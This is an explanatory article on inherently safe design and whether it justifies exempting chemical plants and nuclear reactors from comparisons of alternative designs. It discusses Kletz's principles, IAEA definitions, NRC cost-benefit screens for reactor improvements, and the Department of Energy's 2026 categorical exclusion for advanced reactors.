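# Inherently safe design and whether it excuses comparing alternative designs

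## What inherent safety means and what comparing designs involves

In inherently safe design, engineers remove a hazard or rely on physics to limit it, so they depend less on equipment and people to control it. For example, a site that holds no toxic gas cannot leak it, even if its pumps, alarms or operators fail. Chemical engineers named the idea in the late 1970s, and it has since spread to nuclear power and to discussions of machine learning.

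Before regulators approve construction of a reactor or a chemical plant, they often want the proposal compared with other designs, or with the same design plus more safety features. This comparison takes time and money. Regulators, developers and critics disagree about whether it is needed for a design that cannot cause serious harm, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

### Hazard, risk and four kinds of protection

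A hazard is something that can cause harm. In *Inherently Safer Design*, the chemical engineer Hendershot (2004) gives the examples of a spinning mower blade, a cylinder of compressed air and the toxicity of chlorine gas. A hazard in this sense belongs to a material or its conditions of use, so removing it requires changing one or the other. Storing chlorine in a tank with a thicker wall, for example, does not make it less toxic.

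Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define it as the expected value of the cost. Suppose a year of operation can end in n different ways, each with a probability p and a cost c. The risk R is then

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Because the probabilities add up to one, R can never exceed the largest cost on the list. An alarm or a trained operator lowers the probability of the bad outcomes. A designer who removes most of the toxic stock lowers the largest cost, and therefore the upper limit on R, even if nobody can estimate the probabilities. This is much of the appeal of inherent safety. The weakness of this reasoning is that the sum leaves out any outcome nobody has thought of.

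Engineers usually sort protection into four kinds, all of which can be illustrated by a waterworks that disinfects its water with chlorine gas. Inherent safety means removing a named hazard or limiting it through material, quantity or physical law. The works could replace its chlorine tanks with equipment that makes sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, from salt on site. PNWS-AWWA's *Not Just Your Fathers Chlorine Safety* (2018), a presentation on water treatment, describes systems that do this on demand, with minimum storage. Their solution has a strength of 0.8%, compared with 6% for household bleach and 12.5% for the solution that utilities buy in bulk.

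If the chlorine stays, the works has to manage it with passive, active or procedural safeguards. Passive safeguards work without outside power, signals or operators. An example is a sealed vessel around the cylinder that can hold everything that leaks out. Active safeguards have to detect a problem and act on it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Securing Industrial Chlorine Supplies* (2005) describes a valve that closes automatically and a scrubber, in which a blower draws contaminated air through caustic soda while a pump circulates the soda. The blower and pump stop if the power fails. Procedural safeguards depend on people following rules, such as how to change a cylinder or when to evacuate. Some equipment combines these kinds. Some of the containment vessels that Occupational Health & Safety mentions are passive, but someone has to bring them to the leaking cylinder.

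As a rule of thumb, Hendershot ranks the four strategies from most to least reliable as inherent, passive, active and procedural. He adds that real systems have several hazards and therefore need most or all of the four. For example, utilities buy bleach (hypochlorite) in bulk as a safer substitute for chlorine gas, but acid turns it back into chlorine gas. Water Technology's *Comparison of disinfection alternatives* describes accidents in which someone unloaded a truck of acid into a hypochlorite tank, or the reverse. It also cites a standard handbook's statement that hypochlorite, not stored gas, caused one of the largest chlorine leaks ever at a water treatment plant. Engineers speak of hazard transfer when reducing one hazard creates or enlarges another, or moves the hazard to other people or places.

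### Kletz and the four principles

In June 1974 a bypass pipe gave way at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, releasing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The resulting explosion wrecked the plant and killed 28 people. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, have no doubt that poor engineering of the bypass was the principal cause. They also repeat the observation that the same failure would have done far less harm with a smaller stock of flammable material, with cyclohexane below its normal boiling point, or with a control room further from the plant.

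Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, drew the general lesson in a 1977 lecture, which he published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers already understood that materials, stocks and operating conditions mattered, but according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, no concept had brought these together. Kletz asked whether plants needed so much dangerous material. The underlying idea is much older. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of building a village on high ground instead of holding back the river with dikes.

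In a passage that Chemical Engineering Progress (2012) reprints, Kletz says he does not want to ban large stocks and complains only that designers had never consciously thought about them: "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design". Inherent safety began as a habit of asking what else one could build, so it is a slightly odd reason for not comparing alternative designs.

Later writers have condensed the method into four principles. The examples are Hendershot's.

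- Minimise: use less of the hazardous thing. A European company that made fine chemicals from phosgene, a toxic gas, used to keep many tons of it between one process and the next. It switched to a continuous unit that makes phosgene when the next process calls for it and feeds it straight in, with no storage between.
- Substitute: use something less hazardous. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide, and in the 1930s chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did away with the fire and poison hazards. CFCs then turned out to harm the environment, a hazard transfer on a very large scale. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable again, but as little as 120 grams of it.
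- Moderate: use the hazardous thing in a milder form or under milder conditions. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water cut the distance that a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten.
- Simplify: take out complexity that invites mistakes. One maker of methyl acetate, a solvent, went from ten major pieces of equipment to three, and lost a great deal of piping and instrumentation along the way.

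### The nuclear definitions

Nuclear engineers were describing the inherent safety features of a pressurised water reactor as early as 1961, but by the late 1980s they were using "inherent" and "passive" in conflicting ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to settle the vocabulary in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), known to specialists as TECDOC-626. The report relies on Kletz but notes that he never explicitly defines inherent safety.

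Under a strict definition, a design has an inherent safety characteristic when the choice of material and design concept eliminates a specified hazard. A plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens during an accident. The IAEA treats such a characteristic as absolute because no failure of any kind can defeat it, so there is no probability to estimate. Hendershot also accepts designs that reduce a hazard until its consequences are tolerable.

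A power reactor contains radioactive fission products, which go on giving off heat after shutdown. It also has excess reactivity, meaning a capacity for the chain reaction to speed up. High temperatures, high pressures and energetic chemical reactions can all release energy too. A plant would be inherently safe only if it had none of these hazards, which the IAEA thought impossible at practical sizes. The agency therefore advised against calling a whole nuclear plant, or its reactor, "inherently safe" without naming the hazard eliminated. The drafters also set a "sanity test", which ruled out any definition that would have classed Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

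Passive safety applies to hazards that remain in a design. A safety system needs a signal to start, power to move from its normal state to its protective one, and a means to keep working afterwards. In the IAEA's scheme, a passive system supplies all three internally, through natural laws, the properties of materials or stored energy. The agency divides passive systems into four categories, from most to least passive.

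| Category | What the system may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving parts, no moving fluid | The metal cladding around nuclear fuel |
| B | Moving fluid, but no moving parts | Cooling by natural circulation through a heat exchanger in a pool of water |
| C | Moving parts that the process itself drives | A tank of emergency coolant behind a check valve |
| D | An outside signal to start, with energy only from stored sources and no manual start | Control rods that fall by gravity when fail-safe logic releases them |

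The categories rank systems by how far they rely on themselves, and the IAEA warns against reading them as a ranking of quality. Some of the experts who drafted the document objected to calling check valves passive because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to classify devices by how they work and to treat reliability separately. Passive devices can still break or be sabotaged, and active ones can sometimes work more precisely.

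The line between inherent and passive safety is also less firm in practice than in theory. In 2004 Hendershot classified a reaction vessel strong enough to contain the worst runaway reaction as passive. Eight years later, in Chemical Engineering Progress, he allowed that people might disagree and said that the label did not matter if the design was appropriate. That is surely right for a design engineer, but the label does matter when a regulator waives a requirement because a design is called "inherent".

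### Inherently safe and inherently safer

Chemical engineers mostly avoid "inherently safe" and say "inherently safer". *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines the term as a comparison. A technology is inherently safer only in relation to another technology, and only with respect to stated hazards, their locations and the people they could affect. The same technology may be worse on other hazards, and even if it is safer than the alternative, it may not be safe enough for society to accept.

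"This plant is inherently safe against fire" is a claim about one plant and one hazard, and an inspector could in principle check it by looking for anything that burns. The claim that a plant is "inherently safer" is neither true nor false until someone names the plant it is being compared with. Developers who switch from one claim to the other can make it sound as if a design was found safer than an alternative when nobody compared them.

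### Three kinds of comparison

An alternatives assessment is a documented comparison of a proposed design with other feasible designs, including the same design with added safety features. People who argue over whether to require one often have different kinds of assessment in mind.

The comparison can be between whole designs. The waterworks would compare chlorine gas with hypochlorite made from salt before buying either. Hendershot's industrial example is the manufacture of acrylate esters, which are used in plastics and paints. The older route used acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, which are variously explosive, toxic and corrosive. Most producers now start from propylene. Hendershot readily calls the newer route inherently safer, but he declines to call it inherently safe because flammability is still a hazard. Comparing whole designs is most useful early,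 while the basic chemistry or reactor type is still undecided.

When engineers search for added features, they take the basic design as given and look for other ways to reduce the remaining risk. Hendershot describes one such search at a plant making methyl isothiocyanate, where a pipe burst one weekend in an empty building. Laboratory work traced the rupture to a reaction that nobody had known about. It required water in the waste stream, a closed pipe and a failed steam controller, which had never occurred together in more than 20 years of operation. The company removed water wherever it could, which was an inherent change. It then added high-temperature cut-offs, larger pressure-relief devices and a rule that operators drain heated lines after use. The case shows why engineers have reason to doubt their list of possible outcomes, and why they keep looking for safeguards in a design they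 believe they understand.

The remaining exercise is to test whether it is reasonable to require a possible improvement. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) contain a version of this test in their definition of "practicability". A measure is practicable if an operator can accomplish it within a reasonable time, taking account of environmental, legal, social, technological and economic factors. The environmental factors include any risk that the measure would transfer elsewhere. A 2024 amendment gives the operators it covers until May 2027 to carry out an analysis of safer technologies and alternatives. That deadline may not hold, since The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government proposed undoing parts of the amended rule.

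A design can pass one of these tests and still fail another. For example, a developer might show convincingly that no extra valve or vessel would be worth its cost, even though a different plant could have had far less of the hazard to begin with.

### When US law requires alternatives

In the United States, much of the dispute concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of an action, such as licensing a reactor, before deciding on it. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) describes the three levels of review under the Act.

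- A categorical exclusion covers a category of actions that, in the agency's judgement, do not normally have significant environmental effects. A project that fits the category, and has no extraordinary circumstances, needs neither of the other reviews.
- An environmental assessment is a concise public document in which the agency explains why it finds no significant impact, or why it must go on to a full statement.
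- An environmental impact statement is a detailed analysis of the reasonably foreseeable effects of an action that would significantly affect the environment.

The duty to compare alternatives is clearest for an environmental impact statement, which must cover a reasonable range of them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026) explains. A categorical exclusion does not require this comparison. The definition of an environmental assessment does not mention alternatives, and how much comparison an assessment contains depends on other parts of the Act and on each agency's procedures.

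In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still required a full environmental impact statement for commercial power reactors, though it was re-examining its environmental rules. Applicants had to discuss alternatives to the project and, separately, alternatives that would reduce its environmental harm, so the discussion could include both whole designs and added features. Building elsewhere or not building at all also counts as an alternative to the project, so an alternative need not be another reactor. The commission reviews safety separately, under different regulations, and a reactor excused from the environmental comparison still needs that review.

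The main positions on whether inherent safety excuses a comparison are as follows.

- Where very little risk remains, some argue, no alternative could bring a benefit large enough to justify the search for it.
- The Department of Energy exempts advanced reactors as a class from the two fuller reviews, subject to conditions on each project, and cites their "inherently safe designs" among its reasons.
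- Opponents answer that inherent safety is itself a comparative claim, so that nobody can establish it without looking at other designs.
- An intermediate view accepts an inherent feature in place of a comparison, but only for the hazard it removes and only once evidence shows that it works.
- For AI, Varshney and Alemzadeh hold that designers can build inherent safety into a model by making it interpretable and by excluding inputs with no causal link to the outcome.
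- Sceptics reply that training on data, unlike physical law, does not fix what a system will do, so that any firm limit has to come from outside the learned component.

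## The case that too little risk remains to justify a comparison

If removing all the accident risk left in a reactor would be worth $28,000, and the cheapest change to its hardware costs $500,000, no hardware change is worth making. An engineer can know this without listing the possible changes. This is the strongest argument for approving a very safe design without searching for ways to improve it.

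No improvement can be worth more than the value of removing all the remaining accident risk. If even the cheapest improvement costs more than that, every improvement costs more than it is worth. This also applies to improvements nobody has thought of, provided they cost at least as much as the cheapest known one. The logic is sound, so any dispute has to be about the value of removing the risk or the cost of the cheapest improvement.

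The argument applies only to adding features to a reactor, since a different type of reactor might be safer at no extra cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it in this narrower way, and began doing so after losing a lawsuit.

### The Limerick ruling

The Limerick nuclear plant stands 25 miles from Philadelphia and about eight miles from what was then Pennsylvania's largest maximum security prison. When the NRC licensed it to run at full power, a citizens' group called Limerick Ecology Action went to court, arguing that the NRC had broken the National Environmental Policy Act. The group said the NRC had not adequately considered sabotage, the economic effects of a severe accident after the first year, or "severe accident mitigation design alternatives", which are changes to a plant that would make a severe accident less harmful. A severe accident is one well beyond what the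 plant is designed to withstand, such as one that badly damages the reactor core.

In *Limerick Ecology Action, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with the group about design alternatives and sent the case back to the NRC. According to ELR's case summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that ruled out an environmental review. That August the NRC published the missing analysis, noting that the court had faulted it for not considering a "reasonable set" of alternatives.

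According to Miller and Wachowiak (2006), in *ESBWR Severe Accident Management Design Alternatives*, a report for General Electric, the ruling requires the NRC to consider design alternatives unless it finds that the accidents in question are "remote and speculative", and bars it from making that finding through a general policy statement. On this reading, a very low probability can still excuse the comparison, but someone has to establish it first.

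The NRC later considered such alternatives for standard designs, which it certifies once for use at many sites. It weighs each alternative's cost against its benefit.

### How the NRC prices an improvement

The NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance*, which predates the commission's 2026 general rules, describes the method as a systematic search for improvements that might be worth their cost.

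The analyst starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces how failures could combine into an accident and estimates how often each combination would occur. This shows which failures contribute most to the risk. The analyst then lists changes that would prevent damage to the core or keep radioactive material inside the plant. Ideas for changes can come from the model, lists for similar reactors, a panel of people who know the design, or the public.

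The first screening removes changes that do not apply to the design, are already part of it, duplicate another candidate, cost far too much or would do very little. The analyst then roughly estimates the cost of each remaining change. The estimate leaves out maintenance and the cost of replacement power while the plant is shut for the work, so it errs in favour of the change. The NRC expects a hardware change to cost between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars. A simple procedural change may cost only tens of thousands.

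The analyst then calculates the net value of each change:

Net value = (APE + AOC + AOE + AOSC) − COE

The first four terms are losses that the change would avert, expressed in today's money:

- APE is the public's exposure to radiation.
- AOC is the cost of property damage outside the plant.
- AOE is the exposure of workers.
- AOSC is the plant's own costs, namely cleanup, decontamination and long-term replacement power.
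- COE, the cost of enhancement, is the price of making the change.

The analyst first assumes that the change would eliminate all risk of a severe accident, so the four terms add up to the maximum benefit. If the change would cost more than that, the analyst rejects it. Otherwise, the analyst repeats the calculation with only the accidents that the change could affect and a more careful cost estimate, and tests how much the result depends on the assumptions.

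### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10 million chance of a severe accident each year. The accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, so one rem each to a thousand people is a thousand person-rem. Each person-rem is priced at an assumed $5,200. The accident would also do $10 billion of damage outside the plant and $5 billion inside it. For simplicity, workers receive no dose.

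The public's dose comes to $5.2 billion, which makes the total loss $20.2 billion. Multiplying by the frequency gives an expected loss of $2,020 a year. The plant runs for 60 years, and the analyst discounts future losses at 7% a year, so a loss of one dollar in every year is worth about $14.04 today. The maximum benefit is therefore

$2,020 × 14.04 ≈ $28,000

A hardware change that costs $500,000 has a net value of about minus $472,000, even if it works perfectly. The case against a simple change of procedure is less clear, because its cost could be of the same order as the benefit.

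The result depends far more on some assumptions than on others. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Maximum benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $28,000 |
| $2,000 per person-rem | $24,000 |
| $52,000 per person-rem | $94,000 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $56,000 |
| No discounting | $121,000 |
| Frequency of 1 in a million per year | $284,000 |
| Frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year | $2.8 million |

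No plausible change to the price of radiation exposure or the discount rate alone would justify the hardware. The price would have to reach about $341,000 per person-rem. The frequency, however, would only have to rise to about 1.8 in a million per year, roughly 18 times the starting figure, to justify the hardware.

### Screens of real designs

One of the lowest spending limits comes from GE's filing for the advanced boiling water reactor, *Evaluation of Potential Modifications to the ABWR Design*, which Miller and Wachowiak date to January 1995. GE estimated that accidents would give the surrounding population a probability-weighted dose of 0.269 person-rem over 60 years. At $1,000 per person-rem, it could justify spending at most $269 on a modification.

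GE concluded that no modification was justifiable, but it still reviewed 21 to see which were most attractive. The best was extra piping to flood the top of the containment with water from the fire-fighting system. It would cost at least $100,000, and its cost per person-rem averted was more than 1,600 times too high.

The $269 figure covers less than the NRC's maximum benefit because GE left out the costs of relocating residents, losing the use of land and decontaminating it. GE subtracted savings inside the plant from the price of a modification, which reduced the $1.75 million price of a new high-pressure cooling system by about $6,000. The value of $1,000 per person-rem also looks low, but GE did not discount doses that might occur decades later, which raises the figure. NRC staff later used $5,000 per person-rem to include property damage. At that value and a 7% discount rate, avoiding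 the same 0.269 person-rem would be worth about $315.

Combustion Engineering's *Design Alternatives for the System 80+ Nuclear Power Plant* (1992), an earlier screen of eleven changes, reached the same result by a smaller margin. The most valuable change, a containment spray, was worth $27,600 and cost $1.5 million. The cheapest was worth about $6,000 and cost $100,000.

For GE's later ESBWR, Miller and Wachowiak turned the calculation round and asked how frequent core damage would have to be before a $200,000 change paid for itself. They assumed that an accident would destroy a $3 billion plant and cost another $3 billion to clean up. Over 60 years without discounting, the break-even frequency is

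$200,000 ÷ (60 × $6 billion) ≈ 5.6 in 10 million per year

Their risk assessment put the actual frequency about ten times lower. They also reviewed 230 candidates and took none forward as a design change. Fifty did not apply to the design, 97 were already in it or resembled something that was, and 53 offered no significant safety benefit. The other 30 were procedural, and they left those to the future operator.

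Miller and Wachowiak handled uncertainty in this calculation mainly by leaving a margin of about a factor of ten. The NRC's staff took a more demanding approach to uncertainty for the AP600.

### The AP600 and a hundredfold increase

The AP600 is a Westinghouse reactor with passive safety systems. Westinghouse estimated that failures inside the plant would damage the core 1.7 times in 10 million years. It priced 14 possible changes and found that the best was worth about $50, while the cheapest cost $33,000.

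Travers (1999) submitted the NRC's own assessment to the commissioners in *Final Rule -- AP600 Design Certification*. The staff reviewed more than 120 possible changes to check that Westinghouse had not missed a good one. They recalculated the benefits with a higher dollar value for radiation exposure, a lower discount rate and a longer plant life, and the best change was worth just under $500. When they added the costs of cleanup and replacement power, preventing all accidents was worth $8,000 on average.

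Westinghouse's frequency left out external events. Westinghouse thought that these events, particularly fires inside the plant, would raise it about fourfold, and the staff thought earthquakes could raise it tenfold or more. Some of the main safety features were also unique to the design, so engineers had no operating experience with them and had judged their reliability from analysis and tests. To allow for external events and for accidents missing from the model, the staff multiplied the frequency by 100, which raised the average maximum benefit to $647,000, with a 5% chance that the true value exceeded about $2.3 million.

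At that point the simple argument for stopping no longer worked, because several of the 14 changes cost less than $647,000. The staff had to look at what each change would do.

The alternative that came closest to being justified concerned the valves that let emergency cooling water into the reactor. The water flows from a tank inside the containment through four lines, each with a check valve and a squib valve, which opens when a small explosive charge fires. A defect common to all the valves could block all four lines at once. Fitting two of the lines with valves from a different manufacturer would cost an estimated $570,000 and, if it worked perfectly, could prevent about 72% of core damage.

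With the frequency raised a hundredfold, this change was worth about $466,000 on average, roughly $104,000 less than its cost. Taking 72% of the upper estimate instead gives about $1.6 million, well above the cost. The assessment's text describes the change as "highly cost-effective", which is a little inconsistent with its table, where the cost is about $19,800 per person-rem, nearly four times the NRC's criterion of $5,000.

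The NRC dropped the idea for practical reasons. Few companies make squib valves, and Westinghouse doubted that a second company would design and test a new valve to sell only two per plant. That work could add more than $1 million to the cost. Other types of check valve were available, but engineers considered them less reliable. These reasons seem fair, but they rest on facts about one kind of valve and its suppliers, which nobody could have worked out from the maximum benefit.

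The cheapest change, at an estimated $33,000, was a valve that would close by itself when heat melted a link inside it. Even with the higher frequency, it was worth only about $4,900 on average, and the staff suspected the real cost was perhaps ten times the estimate.

An early version of Westinghouse's list also included a containment spray, at about $415,000, and Westinghouse later made it part of the design. A spray limits releases but does not prevent core damage. After the hundredfold increase, the staff valued even the complete elimination of releases at only $49,000 on average, so the AP600 would not have had the spray if Westinghouse had relied on the cost test alone.

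### What the numbers leave out

The severe accident frequency is the number that matters most and the hardest to check. A fleet of 100 reactors would have one severe accident in about 100,000 years at the frequency in the illustrative example, and one in about 5,600 years at the frequency where the conclusion reverses. A few decades without an accident would be likely at either frequency, so such a record could not show which is closer to the truth.

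A small doubt about the model can therefore outweigh its result. Suppose an analyst is 98% sure that the true frequency is 1 in 10 million, but sees a 2% chance that the model has missed something and the frequency is 1 in 10,000. The weighted average is about 2.1 in a million, which is enough to justify the $500,000 change, and nearly all of it comes from the 2% chance. Travers acknowledges the difficulty. According to the assessment, gaps in the data could contribute more to the risk at such low frequencies than anything in the model. Areas that engineers model poorly or not at all include human error, mistakes in design or construction, rare initiating events and sabotage, which was one of the Limerick group's complaints ten years earlier.

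Analysts also choose which accidents to leave out. Miller and Wachowiak considered only accident sequences with a frequency above 1 in a billion per year and treated the rest as remote and speculative. The effect of this cutoff depends on how finely an analyst divides accidents into sequences. Rare accidents with severe consequences can also matter a great deal. In the ABWR filing, most of the 0.269 person-rem came from groups of accidents that GE put below the same threshold. GE also called them speculative but counted them. Leaving them out would have made the $269 even smaller.

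Another objection is that the formula prices a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of losing $20.2 billion the same as a certain loss of $2,020 a year. People who live near a reactor may not see these as equal, especially if the electricity goes to someone else. Discounting adds to the problem because, at 7% a year, a dollar of damage 60 years from now counts for less than two cents. The NRC lets analysts describe in words important factors they cannot quantify, but the formula does not include those factors.

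### How a wide margin helps

Supporters of the screen can accept that all these numbers are uncertain. Their argument holds as long as the maximum benefit stays below the lowest cost even when the numbers are wrong by as much as anyone can reasonably expect. This is why the NRC recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies assumptions such as the discount rate, the speed of evacuation and the price of a person-rem.

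The ABWR passes this test even if its accident frequency is 100 times higher, because GE's figures would still not justify any of the 21 modifications. The value of removing the entire public dose would rise from $269 to $26,900, while the cheapest modifications cost about $100,000. Savings inside the plant would also grow, but not enough to pay for the modifications that prevent core damage. The illustrative reactor would fail, since its margin is only about 18. Even a margin that large may not be enough if regulators think a hundredfold error is possible.

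Another reply is that accidents missing from the model raise the maximum benefit, but the changes on an engineer's list would not necessarily prevent them. A second type of valve, for example, would not prevent an accident caused by faulty foundations. In their hundredfold increase for the AP600, the staff assumed that each change would remove the same share of the unknown risk as of the known risk. If anything, this made the changes look better than they were.

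The argument is most convincing when the design limits the damage itself and does not depend on a tiny probability. For example, a very small reactor might hold so little radioactive material that its worst accident could cost no more than $50 million. With the same 60 years and 7% discount rate, a $500,000 improvement would pay for itself only if that accident happened more than about once in 1,400 years. Anyone making the argument would need to show that the $50 million limit is real, which depends on quantities and physics, but would not need to defend an estimate of 1 in 10 million.

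This is the best argument for linking inherent safety to an exemption. It applies less well to a large reactor with passive cooling, which still contains the hazard and depends on its cooling system working.

### A small comparison in place of a large one

Even a successful screen involves some comparison. Someone has to analyse the design's possible accidents to find the maximum benefit, and price possible improvements to find the lowest cost.

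Miller and Wachowiak's figure of $200,000 illustrates the second point. They took it from earlier studies of design alternatives, including the one for Limerick, and described it as lower than the cost of any change likely to reduce risk noticeably. Yet GE had estimated that the flooding system for the ABWR would cost about $100,000 and remove more than a fifth of the public's risk. Using $100,000 would halve the break-even frequency for the ESBWR. The design would still pass, but the example shows that the lowest cost is reliable only if the search for alternatives was thorough.

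The developers of all four reactors examined lists of alternatives, and none relied on the maximum benefit alone. A developer with a new kind of reactor can reuse less of the earlier lists, because many of the standard candidates concern pumps and seals that the new design may not have. The NRC considers improvements identified for older classes of reactor unlikely to be worth their cost in new ones, and it was considering other methods for advanced reactors with much lower risk. A short screen could still be enough for such a reactor if its developer has looked for cheap improvements specific to the new design.

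## Exempting a whole class of reactors from comparison

Even a short screen covers only one design at a time, but in February 2026 the US Department of Energy decided that advanced nuclear reactors, as a class, normally have no significant effect on the environment. A reactor in the class needs neither of the fuller environmental reviews, so nobody has to look for alternatives.

The department numbered this categorical exclusion B5.26. It covers a reactor's whole life, from siting to decommissioning, and one project may include several reactors. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Written Record of Support* (2026) contains the text and the reasons for it. The department must find that a project meets two conditions:

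- Its attributes, including its potential stock of fission products, fuel type, reactor design and operating plans, "reduce sufficiently" the risk of harm beyond the site from a release of radioactive or hazardous material.
- It can manage its waste and spent fuel in line with the applicable requirements.

President Trump had required the exclusion in a May 2025 executive order, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, told NPR in *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (KIOS, 2026). Supporters mainly want to save time. An environmental impact statement takes nearly three years on average, according to *Nuclear Power* (Reason, 2026).

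### The department's argument

The department justifies the exclusion by citing advanced fuels, "inherently safe designs" and the quantity of fission products in these reactors. The IAEA advised in 1991 that the hazard a design eliminates should be named, but the department does not name it. The department also writes that projects in the category "typically" have inherent features and passive systems, so the category could include a project that has neither.

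The argument from quantity is better. A reactor cannot release more fission products than it contains, so the department treats that amount as an upper bound on the consequences of an accident.

The bound varies greatly between reactors, however. A reactor produces roughly one gram of fission products for every megawatt-day of heat. The smallest heat output the department cites is 200 kilowatts, and a reactor of that size would create about 73 grams in a year at full power. The largest is 300 megawatts, which would create about 110 kilograms over the same period. Some of these products, such as iodine-131, decay so quickly that their stock levels off at an amount that depends on the reactor's power.

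The exclusion sets no maximum stock, power or operating life for the class as a whole. Instead, the department expects each reactor's stock to limit how long it runs, and leaves the figure to the individual project. A developer of a 200-kilowatt experiment could make a strong case from the small quantity of its material alone, but a developer of a large power reactor could cite the same exclusion while holding thousands of times as much.

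### The review that remains

An exempted project still goes through two checks. In one, the department must consider whether extraordinary circumstances could make the project's effects significant despite the general finding. The department considers the significance of a reactor's effects to depend mainly on local conditions, such as sensitive natural resources at the site.

The public has little part in this check. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, and 25 other organisations filed an objection. The group's *Comments regarding DOE categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors* (2026) notes that the department generally publishes a decision within two weeks after making it. The department may consult outside sources before deciding but does not have to.

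The other check is a safety analysis under the department's nuclear safety regulations. The developer submits the fission product inventory with its plans, and the department must check that someone has calculated it and the possible consequences of an accident. The analysis must also identify the controls that give reasonable assurance of safe operation. This is a serious review, but a design can pass it without anyone asking whether another design would be safer.

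The department cites a dose limit from this analysis as evidence that accidents would have limited consequences. For credible design-basis accidents, those a plant must be able to withstand, the "mitigated" dose outside the site may not exceed 25 rem. The department also has a design goal of 5 rem at the site boundary for the worst such accident. The usual US limit on a member of the public's exposure from a licensed plant is 0.1 rem a year.

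A design can meet a limit on mitigated dose, the dose that remains after safeguards take effect, without being inherently safe. For example, a hypothetical reactor A holds so little material that its worst accident would give a neighbour 0.5 rem with no containment. Hypothetical reactor B would give the same neighbour 2,000 rem, but its containment holds back 99% of the release, which leaves 20 rem. Both meet the 25-rem limit, but B does so only because of its containment. The limit may still be a reasonable safety requirement.

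### Eight earlier reviews

The department's other evidence is a list of eight environmental reviews, none of which found significant effects. Three were the department's own assessments of new projects, two came from the NRC, and two were full impact statements. The eighth concerned the restart of an old reactor.

| Project | Review | Size given in the record | Purpose | Had it run before the review? |
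|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 2014, assessment | None | Testing fuel in bursts of high power | Yes |
| MARVEL | 2021, assessment | Under 100 kW of electricity | Microreactor research | No |
| Versatile Test Reactor | 2022, full statement | 300 MW of heat | Testing fuels and materials | No |
| Pele | 2022, full statement | 1 to 5 MW of electricity | Mobile prototype for the military | No |
| Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment | 2023, assessment | 200 kW of heat | Experiment | No |
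| Abilene Christian University reactor | 2024, assessment | None | Research | No |
| Hermes 2 | 2024, assessment | Two reactors, 35 MW of heat each | Testing, without power production | No |
| DOME | 2025, assessment | None | Test bed for several microreactors | No |

TREAT was the only reactor that had already run when reviewers examined it. The department reports that the assessment's conclusions have held since the reactor restarted in 2017. The other seven reviews are forecasts of small effects. They have some value as evidence, particularly when the margins are wide. For the molten chloride experiment, for instance, the department estimated a yearly dose to the public of 0.0024 millirem, about 1/4,000 of the standard it cites. But the forecasts cannot confirm one another the way seven operating records could.

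The reviews also reach their conclusions differently. For the Abilene reactor, the NRC's staff calculated the dose from a worst hypothetical accident and found it would be a small fraction of what people receive each year from natural radiation, which comes close to demonstrating an upper limit on the dose. For DOME, the department found that accident doses would be low after accounting for the containment and the reactor vessel. It called TREAT "inherently safe" but added operating requirements and administrative controls to keep tests within their limits. In these two cases at least, the small effects depend partly on passive or procedural safeguards.

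The department acknowledges that all the earlier projects were for experiments, testing or demonstration. It extends the exclusion to power production and industrial use because it believes the fuels, designs and fission product stocks would justify this. This extension is the weakest step in the argument. Companies have reasons to build commercial plants larger and run them for decades, both of which can increase the stock of fission products. A power reactor's purpose would make little difference if it matched one of the test reactors in size, fuel and operating life, but the exclusion does not require such a match.

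One of the reviews also shows that a comparison can be useful even when all the effects are small. The department considered building the Versatile Test Reactor in Idaho or at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It expected small radiological effects at either site, but smaller ones in Idaho, where the reactor would be further from the site boundary and fewer people live nearby. Under an exclusion, the department would not have had to compare the two sites.

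### The NRC's alternative

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also written a rule meant to spare developers from repeating the same analyses, but they must show that a general finding fits their plant. Its staff originally drafted the rule for "advanced" reactors, but in April 2024 the commissioners told them to open it to any new reactor that stays within limits set in advance, called bounding values. The final rule, published on 24 April 2026, therefore does not depend on whether a design counts as advanced.

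The rule divides a reactor's environmental effects into 119 issues. For 100 of them, the commission has made a general finding that the effects are small or beneficial. Each finding has its own bounding values for features of the plant, such as its height, noise and water use, or of the site, such as its size and the population around it.

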